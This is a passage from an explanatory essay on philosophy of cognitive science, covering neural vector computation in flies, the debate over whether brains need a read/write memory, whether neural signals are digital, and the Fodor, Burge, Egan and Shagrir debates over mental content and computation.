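The sign changes between positions 3 and 4, where the edge is. The gradual shading produces no such zero-crossing, although intensity rises almost as much across it. Marr and Hildreth repeated the procedure with different amounts of blurring. If an edge turned up in the same place each time, they took it to be a real feature of the scene.

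Some cells in the retina fire most when light falls on a small spot and the ring around it is dark. Others fire most for a dark spot in a bright ring. Both types compare a point with its surroundings, much as the algorithm does. A neuron can't fire at a rate below zero, so the brain needs one type for the positive results and the other for the negative ones. In the table, a dark-spot cell would fire at position 3 and a bright-spot cell at position 4. A third cell that fires only when both of them do, like McCulloch and Pitts's AND gate, would detect the edge. Marr and Hildreth suggested that the "simple cells" of the visual cortex do this for whole rows of such pairs.

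The part of this proposal about the retina has held up better than the part about the cortex. Most vision scientists now describe simple cells as filters for stripes of a particular width and orientation. Marr could still be right that the visual system has to find sharp changes in intensity, since it might use a different algorithm to find them.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. But facts about neurons rule out some algorithms. A neuron needs several milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise a picture in about half a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps one after another. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this argument in 1982 to support connectionism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument counts only against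 algorithms that do everything one step at a time. It doesn't even exclude Sternberg's serial search, because each comparison takes 38 milliseconds, which is long enough for several neural steps.

Patricia Churchland, Piccinini and others hold that a theory of mental computation should begin with the brain rather than with Turing machines. Colombo takes a middle position, arguing that hypotheses about the problem, the algorithm and the mechanism constrain one another. This fits the best-understood cases, including one from the fruit fly brain.

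### How a fly computes its direction of travel

A fly doesn't always travel in the direction it faces, because wind can push it sideways. To keep track of where it has been, it needs to know its direction of travel relative to the outside world. Its eyes provide only its motion relative to its body, so it has to combine this with its heading. For example, a fly that faces east and drifts directly to its right is travelling south.

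Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, showed how the fly's brain computes the direction in which the fly is travelling. The brain represents a vector, a quantity with a length and a direction, as a wave of activity across a row of neurons. Each neuron has an angle θ between 0° and 360°, and its activity for a vector of length r and direction φ is r cos(θ − φ). The height of the wave therefore gives the vector's length, and the position of its peak gives the direction. Adding two waves neuron by neuron gives the wave for the sum of the two vectors.

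Suppose someone walks 3 kilometres north and then 4 kilometres east. If north is 0° and east is 90°, the wave for the first leg is 3cosθ and the wave for the second is 4cos(θ − 90°), which equals 4sinθ.

| Neuron's angle | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km north: 3cosθ | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| 4 km east: 4sinθ | 0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.7 | −3.0 |

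Negative numbers stand for activity below the average level. The sum is itself a wave:

3cosθ + 4sinθ = 5cos(θ − 53°)

This holds because 5cos(θ − 53°) expands to 5cos53° cosθ + 5sin53° sinθ, where 5cos53° is 3 and 5sin53° is 4, to the nearest whole number. The walker is 5 kilometres from the start, in a direction 53° east of north. Each neuron only adds its inputs and does no trigonometry.

The circuit is in the central complex, a region in the middle of the fly's brain. EPG cells there have a bump of activity whose position indicates the fly's heading. Four groups of PFN cells copy this bump as a wave. The height of each group's wave depends on how much of the fly's motion is towards its front left, front right, back left or back right. The fibres of the two forward groups, called PFNd, run to another part of the region with a sideways shift of about an eighth of its width, which turns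 the vector each wave represents by 45°. The fibres of the two backward groups, called PFNv, have the same shift, but they connect to the input ends of hΔB cells, whose output ends are half the width away. This adds another 180°. The hΔB cells add up the four waves.

For the fly that faces east and drifts right, the two right-hand vectors are long and the left-hand vectors are short. The long vectors point 45° and 135° clockwise from its head, or southeast and southwest on a map, and their sum points south.

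To test this, Lyu and colleagues fixed flies in place inside a cylinder of lights and let them beat their wings. A bright dot moved as the fly steered, like a distant sun, while a field of dimmer dots simulated travel in six directions. In 13 flies, the angle between the heading bump and the hΔB bump matched the simulated direction of travel relative to the body. The heights of the four PFN waves also changed with direction as the theory requires. Lyu and colleagues predicted the position of the hΔB bump very accurately by adding four cosine curves, each multiplied by the measured height of its wave, without adjusting any numbers to fit.

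They then changed parts of the circuit.

| Intervention | Effect on the travel signal |
|---|---|
| Block the output of the heading cells | It continues, but no longer follows the visual landmark |
| Silence the backward cells | It lines up more closely with the heading |
| Excite the backward cells | It points about 180° away from the heading |
| Silence the forward cells | It points about 180° away from the heading, on average |

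All four results are what one would expect if the brain adds these vectors. They are also the kind of evidence that Geiger and colleagues' account of implementation calls for, since changing one variable in the circuit has the effect the algorithm predicts. One weakness is that, for technical reasons, Lyu and colleagues recorded from cells that receive the hΔB cells' signal, not from the hΔB cells themselves. Another is that about 70 per cent of the flies in the last three tests flew too poorly to include. But Lu, Behbahani, Hamburg and colleagues independently located the same computation in the same region (*Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, 2022).

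A later paper, *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), describes how other cells compare the fly's heading with a goal direction and produce a signal to turn left or right.

Another study shows why the hardware matters to the algorithm. In principle, two vectors could represent any direction of travel if each could also point backwards. The travel circuit needs four because its cells can pass on a signal only when they are excited, the same limit that led Marr to posit two types of retinal cell. Ishida, Sethi and colleagues (2023), in *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain*, found a group of wind-sensitive cells without this limit. When strongly inhibited, these cells produce a different kind of electrical spike, and the wave across the group flips by about 180°. Two vectors can therefore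 represent wind from any direction. When Ishida and colleagues reduced the supply of a calcium channel protein, the cells rarely produced these spikes and responded less to wind from behind. A psychologist could work out that the fly adds vectors without knowing about calcium channels, but would need to know about them to work out how many it adds.

### Do animals need a computer's kind of memory?

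Animals also have to store the results of such computations. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam King argued that animals need a memory much like a computer's, and that neuroscientists have not discovered how a brain could have one. According to the Brains Blog's summary, *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), they argue that many cognitive functions require a read/write memory, but neuroscience and connectionism do not allow for one. They think this memory is probably in molecules such as RNA, so neuroscientists should adopt a digital computational theory of cognition.

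A read/write memory lets a system store a value and retrieve it later for use in a calculation. The memory is addressable if the system can retrieve a value by specifying where it is stored, without any information about the value itself. Many neural networks have a different kind of memory, in which retrieving an item requires supplying part of it.

Gallistel and King's best example is the western scrub jay. The bird hides food in many places and remembers where each item is, what it is, when it hid it and whether it has already eaten it. It uses these records to judge, for instance, whether a worm is likely to have gone bad, or to plan a route between hiding places. A jay with 100 hiding places has 4,950 pairs of places it might travel between. Nothing could prepare it for the particular pair it will need, so Gallistel and King think it must store the locations separately and combine any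 two when needed.

Gallistel (2017) gives a similar example about honeybees in *The Coding Question*. Bees that found no nectar at their usual feeding place sometimes flew straight to a second place, which they knew about only from the dances of other bees. If the first place is 300 metres east and 400 metres north of the hive, and the second is 500 metres east and 100 metres north, subtracting the first position from the second gives the route, which is 200 metres east and 300 metres south. Gallistel challenges anyone who doubts that bees do arithmetic on stored numbers to explain how else they find the way.

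Gallistel and King doubt that either of the mechanisms neuroscientists usually propose for memory is suitable. Activity could circulate in a loop of neurons, but random noise would degrade the signal within minutes. Experience can also strengthen or weaken synapses, but Gallistel complains that nobody has explained how a number could be written into synapses and read out again.

Peter Dayan and John Donahoe replied that biologically plausible networks can account for at least some of these cases without anything like a read/write memory. A desert ant wanders until it finds food and then heads directly home, so it must keep a running total of its movements. In *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, Mole (2014) grants that the ant has a read/write memory but denies that this memory requires an unknown mechanism. Mole defends a model by Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues that keeps the running total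 with 5,151 neurons. Gallistel and King had criticised a model with more than two billion connections in one of its parts.

Bernardet's model has 36 columns of 100 memory cells, one column for each compass direction. As the ant walks in a direction, signals arrive at that column at a rate proportional to the ant's speed. Each signal has a 5 per cent chance of switching on any given cell, and cells stay on once switched on. The number of active cells in a column therefore shows roughly how far the ant has gone in that direction. The network then combines the columns to find the overall direction. On the recorded paths of real ants, its error was about 20°, similar to the ants' own.

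The record is only approximate, because a cell that is already on can't come on again. After 14 signals about half the cells in a column are active, and after 28 about three quarters are, so later steps add less to the recorded distance than earlier ones. Longer journeys would need more cells. More seriously, continuous firing could plausibly store something during one trip, but not over a winter. Mole recognises that the argument covers only the ant, and thinks Gallistel is probably right about more sophisticated abilities.

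Some insects do have longer-lasting memories of this kind. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* reports that bumblebees keep several routes home in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar feeding place. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* responds to Gallistel's challenge with a model of how synapses could store such routes. In the model, when the insect finds food, the strengths of one memory neuron's synapses change to copy the current wave of activity, which represents the way home. If that neuron fires later, it subtracts the stored wave from the current one. An insect that finds one feeding place empty can then activate the neuron for another and steer straight towards it.

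This model does the subtraction that Gallistel says bees must do, and its memory is arguably addressable, because activating a neuron retrieves the vector without specifying its value. The model does both with ordinary synapses. If it is right, some insects do need what Gallistel and King say they need, but known mechanisms can supply it, contrary to their claim. However, it is still only a model, and it performs only one kind of calculation, whereas the jay uses its records for several.

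A recent experiment provides some indirect support. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) let flies follow the edge of a virtual plume of vinegar scent for ten minutes, then removed the plume while the flies were outside it. The flies kept walking in the direction that had led back to it, even after hundreds of millimetres. Neurons known to encode a fly's goal also signalled the direction back to the plume. Siliciano and colleagues suggest that the fly stores this direction in a wave-like pattern of synaptic strengths, but they have not yet shown that it does.

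Gallistel's best evidence for storage inside cells comes from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Researchers repeatedly stimulated the input fibres of a single Purkinje cell in a ferret, then stimulated a second input after a fixed delay. After 30 to 200 or more repetitions, the first stimulus alone made the cell stop firing for as long as the usual delay, however long the stimulus lasted. Drugs that block inhibition from neighbouring cells didn't prevent the pause, but a drug that blocks a particular receptor on the Purkinje cell did. This is good evidence that a mechanism within the cell times and remembers the delay, but much weaker evidence for a general memory, since nobody has shown that other cells can retrieve the stored delay and use it in a different calculation.

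Another critic disputes inferring from animals' behaviour that their brains do arithmetic. According to *Computation and cognitive maps*, ants sometimes behave as if the distance from A to B differed from the distance from B to A. They may therefore remember a network of paths rather than coordinates, and connectionist models can account for such a network equally well. According to the Brains Blog, Gallistel and King attack a straw man, because most cognitive neuroscientists already accept that the brain has representations. That objection is fair, but accepting representations doesn't explain how a jay retrieves the right one.

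### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Perhaps the brain has a read/write memory that neuroscientists haven't recognised. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods could reveal how a device much simpler than the brain works. They simulated a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviour.

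Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording tried this method on a simulated microprocessor, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest stopped some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that some games happened to need, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

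They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. Some were strongly related to it, although none of the five they examined directly controlled brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these revealed little about the flow of information. One statistical method did pick out the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory, but someone who didn't already know what the signal was for would have had trouble learning it that way.

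Jonas and Kording's results count against the hope that more data will be enough, not against neuroscience in general. They don't claim that brains are like chips. They note that their chip only started the games, with nobody playing, and that the damage would have been easier to interpret if the tasks had required a single operation. They also say that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test. Theorists had already worked out how waves of activity could add vectors, which gave Lyu and colleagues such a hypothesis and let them predict what should happen when they silenced a particular group of cells.

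### Are neural signals digital?

Jonas and Kording call neural systems analog. Others have compared spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, with the 0s and 1s of a digital computer. Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that typical neural signals are neither digital nor analog.

A digital computer operates on strings of symbols, which must belong to a definite number of types and come in a definite order. A spike either occurs or doesn't, so McCulloch and Pitts could treat a spike as a 1 and silence as a 0, but only because they divided time into equal steps. Without a common clock, it is unclear how many 0s a pause contains or where one string ends and the next begins. The rate of firing also often matters, and it varies by degrees. But spikes are separate events, so they don't form a purely analog signal, which has no separate parts. Piccinini and Bahar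 therefore conclude that neural computation is neither digital nor analog, but a kind of its own.

One possible reply, which Jonas and Kording mention, is that the brain's rhythms serve as clocks. Gallistel gives another reason to expect something closer to a digital code. If a neuron signaled numbers up to 1,000 by how many times it spiked, it could need ten seconds at 100 spikes per second. But ten signals that can each take two values can distinguish 1,024 numbers. Gallistel suggests that the order of long and short gaps between spikes might matter, as the order of dots and dashes does in Morse code.

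Large groups of neurons can avoid the delay, however, by sending their spikes at about the same time. The fly's heading signal doesn't need a long count either, because the position of the bump indicates the angle. This is evidence against the view that brains must use a digital code for quantities. The fly may still use the timing of individual spikes. The imaging method can't rule this out because it measures calcium, which changes more slowly than the spikes.

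If Piccinini and Bahar are right, neurons still compute in the generic sense, but classical computationalists have to explain how the brain could produce discrete symbols from signals that are not digital. This is possible in principle, since digital computers are made of parts whose voltages vary continuously. Gallistel and King acknowledge that nobody yet has a well-supported theory of how the brain would do it.

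### Metabolism and simplification

Most computational models leave out what neurons do to stay alive. Colombo asks whether processes that seem merely metabolic also contribute to computation, since the brain uses far less energy than any artificial system that can do comparable work. Mazviita Chirimuuta discusses this possibility in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). Philipp Haueis and David Colaço address how models of mental capacities should take metabolism into account in *Metabolic Considerations for Cognitive Modeling* (2025).

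Computationalists can accept that a neuron's energy supply affects its signalling. Some neurons have channels that open when the cell's energy runs low, which makes the cell fire less. A model of such a cell can include its energy supply as another variable. Energy use can also help researchers choose between algorithms. Gallistel, for example, objects that signalling by firing rate is wasteful. But something can keep a system running without being part of its computation, as a laptop's battery does. A metabolic process is like the battery unless changes in it systematically affect the result.

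Chirimuuta raises a more general objection: neuroscientists have to simplify the brain to understand it, but they shouldn't mistake a useful simplification for the brain itself. A neat algorithm may reflect the limits of what scientists can understand as much as it reflects what neurons do.

The fly circuit is a good test of this objection. Describing it as adding vectors is a simplification, because the height of the hΔB wave increases with speed mainly when the fly is moving forwards, so the wave doesn't accurately represent the length of the travel vector in every direction. But the same description correctly predicted what would happen when Lyu and colleagues silenced or excited particular cells. We would have little reason to expect those predictions to succeed if the vectors were only a convenient summary of the recordings.

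Chirimuuta's supporters can answer that the experiment was simplified too. A fly held still among artificial lights has less to respond to than one flying through a garden, so its brain may look more orderly. Recordings from flies moving freely in real wind would show whether the model still works in less controlled conditions.

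## Does what a mental state is about matter to the computation?

The wave of activity across the fly's hΔB cells represents the fly's direction of travel, but the neurons would add up their inputs in the same way if the wave represented something else or nothing. Likewise, the machine in Fodor's account of reasoning takes the same steps whatever its symbols are about. If the form of the symbols determines every step, it is hard to see what their meaning explains.

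### Methodological solipsism

Fodor accepted much of this conclusion. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (Fodor, 1980), he proposed a "formality condition", on which mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations, and not to semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning. Fodor admitted that he couldn't define "formal" exactly, but roughly, an operation is formal if we can specify it without mentioning what the representations mean. "Formal" therefore covers more than syntax. Rotating a mental image is a formal operation, for example, although images have no obvious syntax.

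This condition excludes much of what we normally call mental. People can know only what is true, so whether a woman knows that the tap works depends partly on whether it does work. Fodor concluded that there can be a psychology of belief but not of knowledge. Strictly speaking, there can't be a psychology of seeing either, because nobody can see what isn't there.

He illustrated the idea with a Turing machine whose sense organs write symbols on its tape. The machine's next step depends only on what those symbols are. It would take the same step whether they correctly described its surroundings or were typed by a demon trying to deceive it, like the one in Descartes's thought experiment.

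Fodor thought that psychologists and programmers already worked on this assumption. One example was a program by Terry Winograd, which Fodor called "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". The program could discuss a set of blocks more or less in English, plan how to rearrange them and report what it had done, but the blocks didn't exist. Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if they did.

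Fodor's methodological solipsism is the view that psychologists who want to explain how mental states cause behaviour should ignore a person's surroundings, except for the representations that the senses provide. It is a claim about method and does not imply solipsism, the doctrine that nothing exists outside one's own mind. Fodor still held that thoughts are about things. Thinking that Sam is silly differs in content from thinking that Sally is depressed, and a psychologist can recognise the difference as long as the two thoughts involve symbols of different forms.

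### Is content as idle as a shadow?

In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that psychologists should leave content out of their explanations altogether. He granted that mental states have content. But if the form of the symbols already explains which thoughts lead to which others, adding what the thoughts are about seems to explain nothing more. Devitt (1991) calls this difficulty for Fodor "Stich's Puzzle" in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*.

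The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a car's shadow to illustrate the worry that what a mental state is about has no effect on behavior. As a car drives along a road, the shadow's position at one moment is a good guide to its position at the next, but the car causes both. Similarly, wanting water may reliably lead people to the sink only because the desire involves a symbol of a certain form, and that form alone causes them to go.

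It would be surprising if what a mental state is about made no difference to behaviour, since we normally think that a thirsty woman goes to the sink because she wants water and not juice. Fodor answered that formal processes implement the processes we describe in terms of content. If she had wanted juice, a different symbol would have been active and she would have gone to the refrigerator, so her behaviour does depend on what she wants. But this answer works only if every difference in content comes with a difference in form, and one of Putnam's thought experiments suggests that some do not.

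### Twin Earth

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O. The liquid looks and tastes the same but has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated as XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth and has a duplicate, Twin Oscar, on Twin Earth. (Human bodies contain water, so the two couldn't be exact duplicates, but the argument doesn't depend on the choice of water.) Putnam argued that XYZ isn't water and that Twin Oscar's word "water" refers to XYZ.

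The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts. When Oscar thinks that water quenches thirst, his thought is about H₂O, while Twin Oscar's is about XYZ. Their brains are doing the same thing, and their mental symbols have the same form, but the contents of their thoughts differ.

Philosophers call content that depends on the environment in this way wide content. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the person, so Oscar and Twin Oscar must share it. Some internalists, including Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal, think all content is narrow, and that both Oscars think about a broader kind of liquid that includes H₂O and XYZ. Others accept wide content but think psychologists also need narrow content. Fodor held this view in the 1980s and later gave it up.

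There are two main arguments for keeping wide content out of psychology. According to the argument from causation, the environment can affect what people do only by changing their brains. The difference between H₂O and XYZ doesn't affect the Oscars' brains, so it can't affect their behaviour. According to Stich's argument from explanation, a science should classify mental states by what is inside the person, so psychologists should treat the Oscars as being in the same state.

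Burge answered the second argument by pointing out that other sciences don't follow this rule. Biologists count an organ as a heart roughly because its function, in its normal surroundings, is to pump blood. A similar lump of muscle with some other function wouldn't be a heart, even if it contracted in the same way. If biologists can classify organs by their relations to other things, it is unclear why psychologists can't classify mental states that way too.

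The argument from causation is harder to answer. Externalists, who think that at least some content is wide, agree that nothing outside the head can affect behaviour without affecting the brain. But they can object that the argument describes behaviour too narrowly. The Oscars move their arms in the same way, but only Oscar gets a drink of water, and his wanting water seems to help explain why. An internalist can reply that the difference in what they drink comes from what is in the taps, so the example doesn't show that wide content itself helps explain behaviour.

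Burge has a better argument, based on what psychologists do. He holds that they identify perceptual states by the shapes, sizes and colours of things outside the perceiver. *Individualism Computation and Perceptual Content* notes that he and several others have read Marr's theory of vision this way. We can test this claim on a simple computation that psychologists understand well.

### How people combine sight and touch

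Suppose you look at a bar while holding it between your finger and thumb. Sight and touch each give you an estimate of its height, and both estimates vary a little around the true value. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch. Squaring these gives variances of 1 and 4 mm².

If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, and you have no earlier expectation about the height, the best estimate is a weighted average. Each sense's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance. With σ for the standard deviation, the weight for sight is

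w = (1/σ²sight) / (1/σ²sight + 1/σ²touch) = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

Touch gets the remaining 0.2. If the bar looks 55 mm high and feels 50 mm high, the combined estimate is

0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54 mm

This is the best estimate in the sense that it varies least around the true height, as we can see by trying other weights.

| Weight for sight | Weight for touch | Variance of the combined estimate |
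|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

A simple average of sight and touch is worse than sight alone, but an average that gives touch a small weight is better than either sense alone.

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine the senses in this way. Four people looked at a raised bar through stereo glasses, felt it with finger and thumb, or did both. Each trial presented two bars for a second each, and the person said which was taller. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by adding four levels of noise to the picture.

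They first measured each sense separately. With touch alone, people could tell two bars apart 84 per cent of the time when the heights differed by about 8.5 per cent. With sight alone, they needed a difference of about 4 per cent when the picture was clear and about 20 per cent when it was noisiest. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so they predict a weight for sight of about 0.82 with the clear picture and 0.15 with the noisiest.

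Ernst and Banks then let people use both senses, but made the seen and felt heights of one bar differ by up to 6 mm, which nobody noticed. People compared this bar with ordinary ones, and the height of the ordinary bar that seemed equal showed how much weight each sense had. For example, if a bar that looked 58 mm high and felt 52 mm seemed equal to an ordinary bar of 57 mm, sight had a weight of 5/6.

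The measured weights were close to the predictions at every level of noise. People were also more precise with both senses than with either one alone, by about the predicted amount. The noise varied at random from trial to trial, so the weights must have adjusted within a second. Gepshtein and colleagues (2005) note that the seen and felt objects in this work were in the same place, so we can't assume that people combine the senses equally well when the objects are apart.

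The results don't show that the brain calculates variances. Ernst and Banks suggested a simpler mechanism, in which some neurons respond to seen heights and others to felt heights, and each neuron responds most to a particular height. Noise spreads the activity over more neurons, which flattens the peak. If the brain multiplies the two patterns, the sharper peak has more influence on the result, so the brain doesn't have to calculate weights.

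### Numbers, symbols or sizes?

The numbers in the explanation depend on the unit we choose. In inches, the two readings are about 2.17 and 1.97, and the combined estimate is about 2.13, but nothing about the person has changed. The explanation also doesn't mention the shapes of any symbols.

The height of the bar seems to matter more. Averaging the two signals makes sense because both are about the height of the same object. Averaging the height of a bar with the width of a door would be pointless, however reliable the two measurements were. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are also best only because they bring the estimate close to the true height.

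But Ernst and Banks's bar, like Winograd's blocks, didn't exist. Participants saw an arrangement of dots and felt two motorised devices push back against their fingers. Fodor could say this supports methodological solipsism, since the process worked without a bar. Burge could reply that the signals stand for heights because of people's normal relations to real objects, just as a false belief about the tap is still about the tap. The experiment fits both accounts, so we have to ask which explains it better.

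### Laws about content and mechanisms without it

In the 1990s Fodor gave up narrow content and separated two levels of explanation. He now held that the laws of psychology concern wide content, while formal processes are the mechanism that makes those laws true. Given the reliabilities above, a law might predict that someone will judge a bar to be 54 mm high if it looks 55 mm high and feels 50 mm high to them. A mechanism that responds only to the form of its symbols would produce that judgement.

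The main objection is again Stich's, that if the mechanism already explains the judgement, it isn't clear what the law adds. One good answer is that it adds generality. Two people might use symbols of quite different forms for the same height, and a law about heights covers both. That gives psychologists a reason to keep talking about content, but it doesn't by itself show that content causes anything.

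Burge responds to the objection by asking what the formal symbols add. Ernst and Banks explained people's judgements in terms of heights and reliabilities, and suggested a mechanism made of neurons. They did not need a third description in terms of symbols identifiable without mentioning heights or neurons. The philosophers Fabrizio Calzavarini and Alfredo Paternoster have argued that cognitive scientists give formal syntax an important role elsewhere. It certainly has one in Fodor's explanation of deduction.

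### Computations defined by content

Burge, Christopher Peacocke and Michael Rescorla think that a description can be both computational and intentional. Peacocke calls such descriptions content-involving. On this view, a psychologist who says that the visual system computes an object's size from its image on the retina and its estimated distance has already described a computation, and doesn't need to restate it without mentioning size and distance.

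This is compatible with the formal models of computation that logicians use. The unary adder's table, for example, doesn't specify what makes two symbols the same. We usually identify symbols by their shape, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rescorla argues that we can sometimes identify them by their wide content instead. The rules can be equally mechanical in both cases.

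In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla proposes that a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. One example is a controller for a two-floor lift. The model has four states, such as "the door is open and the lift is on the first floor", and rules for which state follows when someone presses a button. Although the model is an ordinary finite automaton, nothing without a door can implement it. Similarly, a psychologist could define a state as an estimate that something is 54 mm high, and only a system with that estimate could be in it.

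If computations can depend on wide content, Oscar and Twin Oscar might perform different computations even though their brains do exactly the same thing. Critics such as Fodor object that an explanation of the mechanism should leave out the history that connects a person's thoughts with H₂O or XYZ, because only what is present in the brain can affect the next step. Supporters can answer that neuroscientists will describe the mechanism, so psychologists needn't describe it again in terms of formal symbols. This answer works well for sight and touch. But a description of neurons applies only to creatures with similar neurons, and some computationalists want to know what a very different mechanism would have to share with ours to do the same thing.

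### Egan's mathematical functions

Frances Egan agrees that the underlying theory should leave out what mental states are about, but she doesn't replace it with formal symbols. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) argues that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. The mechanism's inputs and outputs represent the function's inputs and outputs, which Egan calls their mathematical content. Marr's filter for finding edges would compute the same function if light behaved differently, or if the filter were part of the ear.

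In contrast, Egan regards what she calls cognitive content, such as "edge" or "height", as a gloss, an informal description that helps us see how computing the function explains the ability we wanted to understand.

Egan's main example is an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of nearby objects. Scientists therefore describe it as representing edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently. Its states vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the animals there see what is around them. The two mechanisms compute the same functions by the same algorithms.

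Egan then imagines a textbook for readers on both planets, which says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. The computational theory stays the same, but readers now need an appendix to explain how edgedows relate to the things around them. Egan concludes that we choose contents to suit what we want to explain.

Egan applies the same idea more widely in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), she claims that mental states don't have their contents essentially, and that we always have practical reasons for attributing contents to them. When a frog snaps at a fly, for example, its internal state varies with flies, food and small dark moving things. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment might choose "fly" as the state's content, someone studying its survival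 might choose "food", and someone studying how it catches prey might choose "small dark moving thing".

On Egan's view, a complete theory also includes facts about which internal states normally vary with which things in the environment. For sight and touch, one such fact is that both signals normally vary with the height of the object in someone's hand. That is enough to explain why averaging the signals is useful, so we needn't add that they represent height.

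Critics object that the numbers in Egan's functions depend on our choice of units, as the example with inches shows, so they can't be what matters in a psychological explanation. According to *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026), Egan responds by comparing computation with measurement. We can say that an object has a mass of seven grams without thinking it has some special relation to the number seven. The numbers help us describe how masses are related, and likewise how mental states cause one another.

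This answer deals with the problem about units, but Orlandi asks whether mathematical content is really content. If it is only a way of matching physical states with numbers, there seems little reason to say that the brain represents numbers. Orlandi also rejects the conclusion that content depends on our interests. We may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent when it sees prey, but that doesn't mean they represent nothing. Some answers are clearly better than others because of how the toad's brain works and where the toad lives.

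In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen likewise accepts Egan's distinction between the two kinds of content but denies that cognitive content is only a gloss. Part of this dispute may be about words, since Egan accepts that the signals from eye and hand vary with height and that people use them to judge height, and many philosophers would say that such signals represent height. The substantive disagreement is over whether there is a fact about content beyond such correlations and uses, and the experiment with the bar gives no reason to think there is.

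### One gate, two functions

Egan also assumes that we can say which mathematical function a mechanism computes before we ask what its states are about. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies call her realism about the physical structures that carry content and her pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir gives a reason to doubt that we can identify the function without considering what the states are about.

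For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high unless both its inputs are low. If high voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0, the gate computes "or". If we swap the two numbers, the same gate computes "and".

| Input voltages | Output voltage | With high = 1 | With low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
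| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Shagrir imagines the gate in a robot arm, with sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. In one version, high inputs represent pressure, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. The arm might use this to stop when it bumps into something. In the other version, low inputs represent pressure, and a low output represents pressure on both sides. The arm might use this to lift an object only after gripping it properly. Although the gate is the same, "or" explains the first arm's behaviour and "and" explains the second's. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

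Shagrir's semantic account goes further than Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", because it implies that content also helps determine which computation a system performs. If Shagrir is right, Egan can't treat content as a gloss without treating the computation as partly a gloss too.

Shagrir makes a related argument about the neurons that hold our eyes in position between movements. Their input represents the eyes' velocity, and their output represents the eyes' position. If the eyes turn at 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second, they end up 10 degrees from where they started. The network produces its output by integrating its input, or adding it up over time, so the two signals are related in the same way as the eyes' actual velocity and position. Shagrir thinks this match helps explain why the network does its job, and that we can't describe the match without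 saying what the signals represent.

Egan can again reply that the signals need only vary with the velocity and position of the eyes. The gate is a harder case for her, and Shagrir says she has not yet explained how she would deal with it. She might build on her earlier argument, in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* (2012), that to find out what a mechanism computes we should look at the processes that use its output. The two arms use the gate's output differently, so we may be able to choose between "or" and "and" without mentioning content.

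Piccinini gives a similar answer, appealing to the gate's connections with the sensors and motors. Shagrir replies that the same problem arises for the whole system, including those connections. Some philosophers then appeal to facts about the environment, but these may be the facts that Shagrir thinks give the voltages their content.

Others, including Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, deny that we have to choose. They think the gate performs one computation, which is fully described by saying that its output is low only when both inputs are low. "Or" and "and" are two ways of labelling it. This seems the simplest account of the gate itself, and it avoids an unwelcome consequence of Shagrir's view, that a brain without representations couldn't compute. But to explain why one arm stops when it touches something and the other waits until it has a firm grip, we also have to know which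 voltage goes with pressure.

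## What are the strongest arguments that thinking is not computation?

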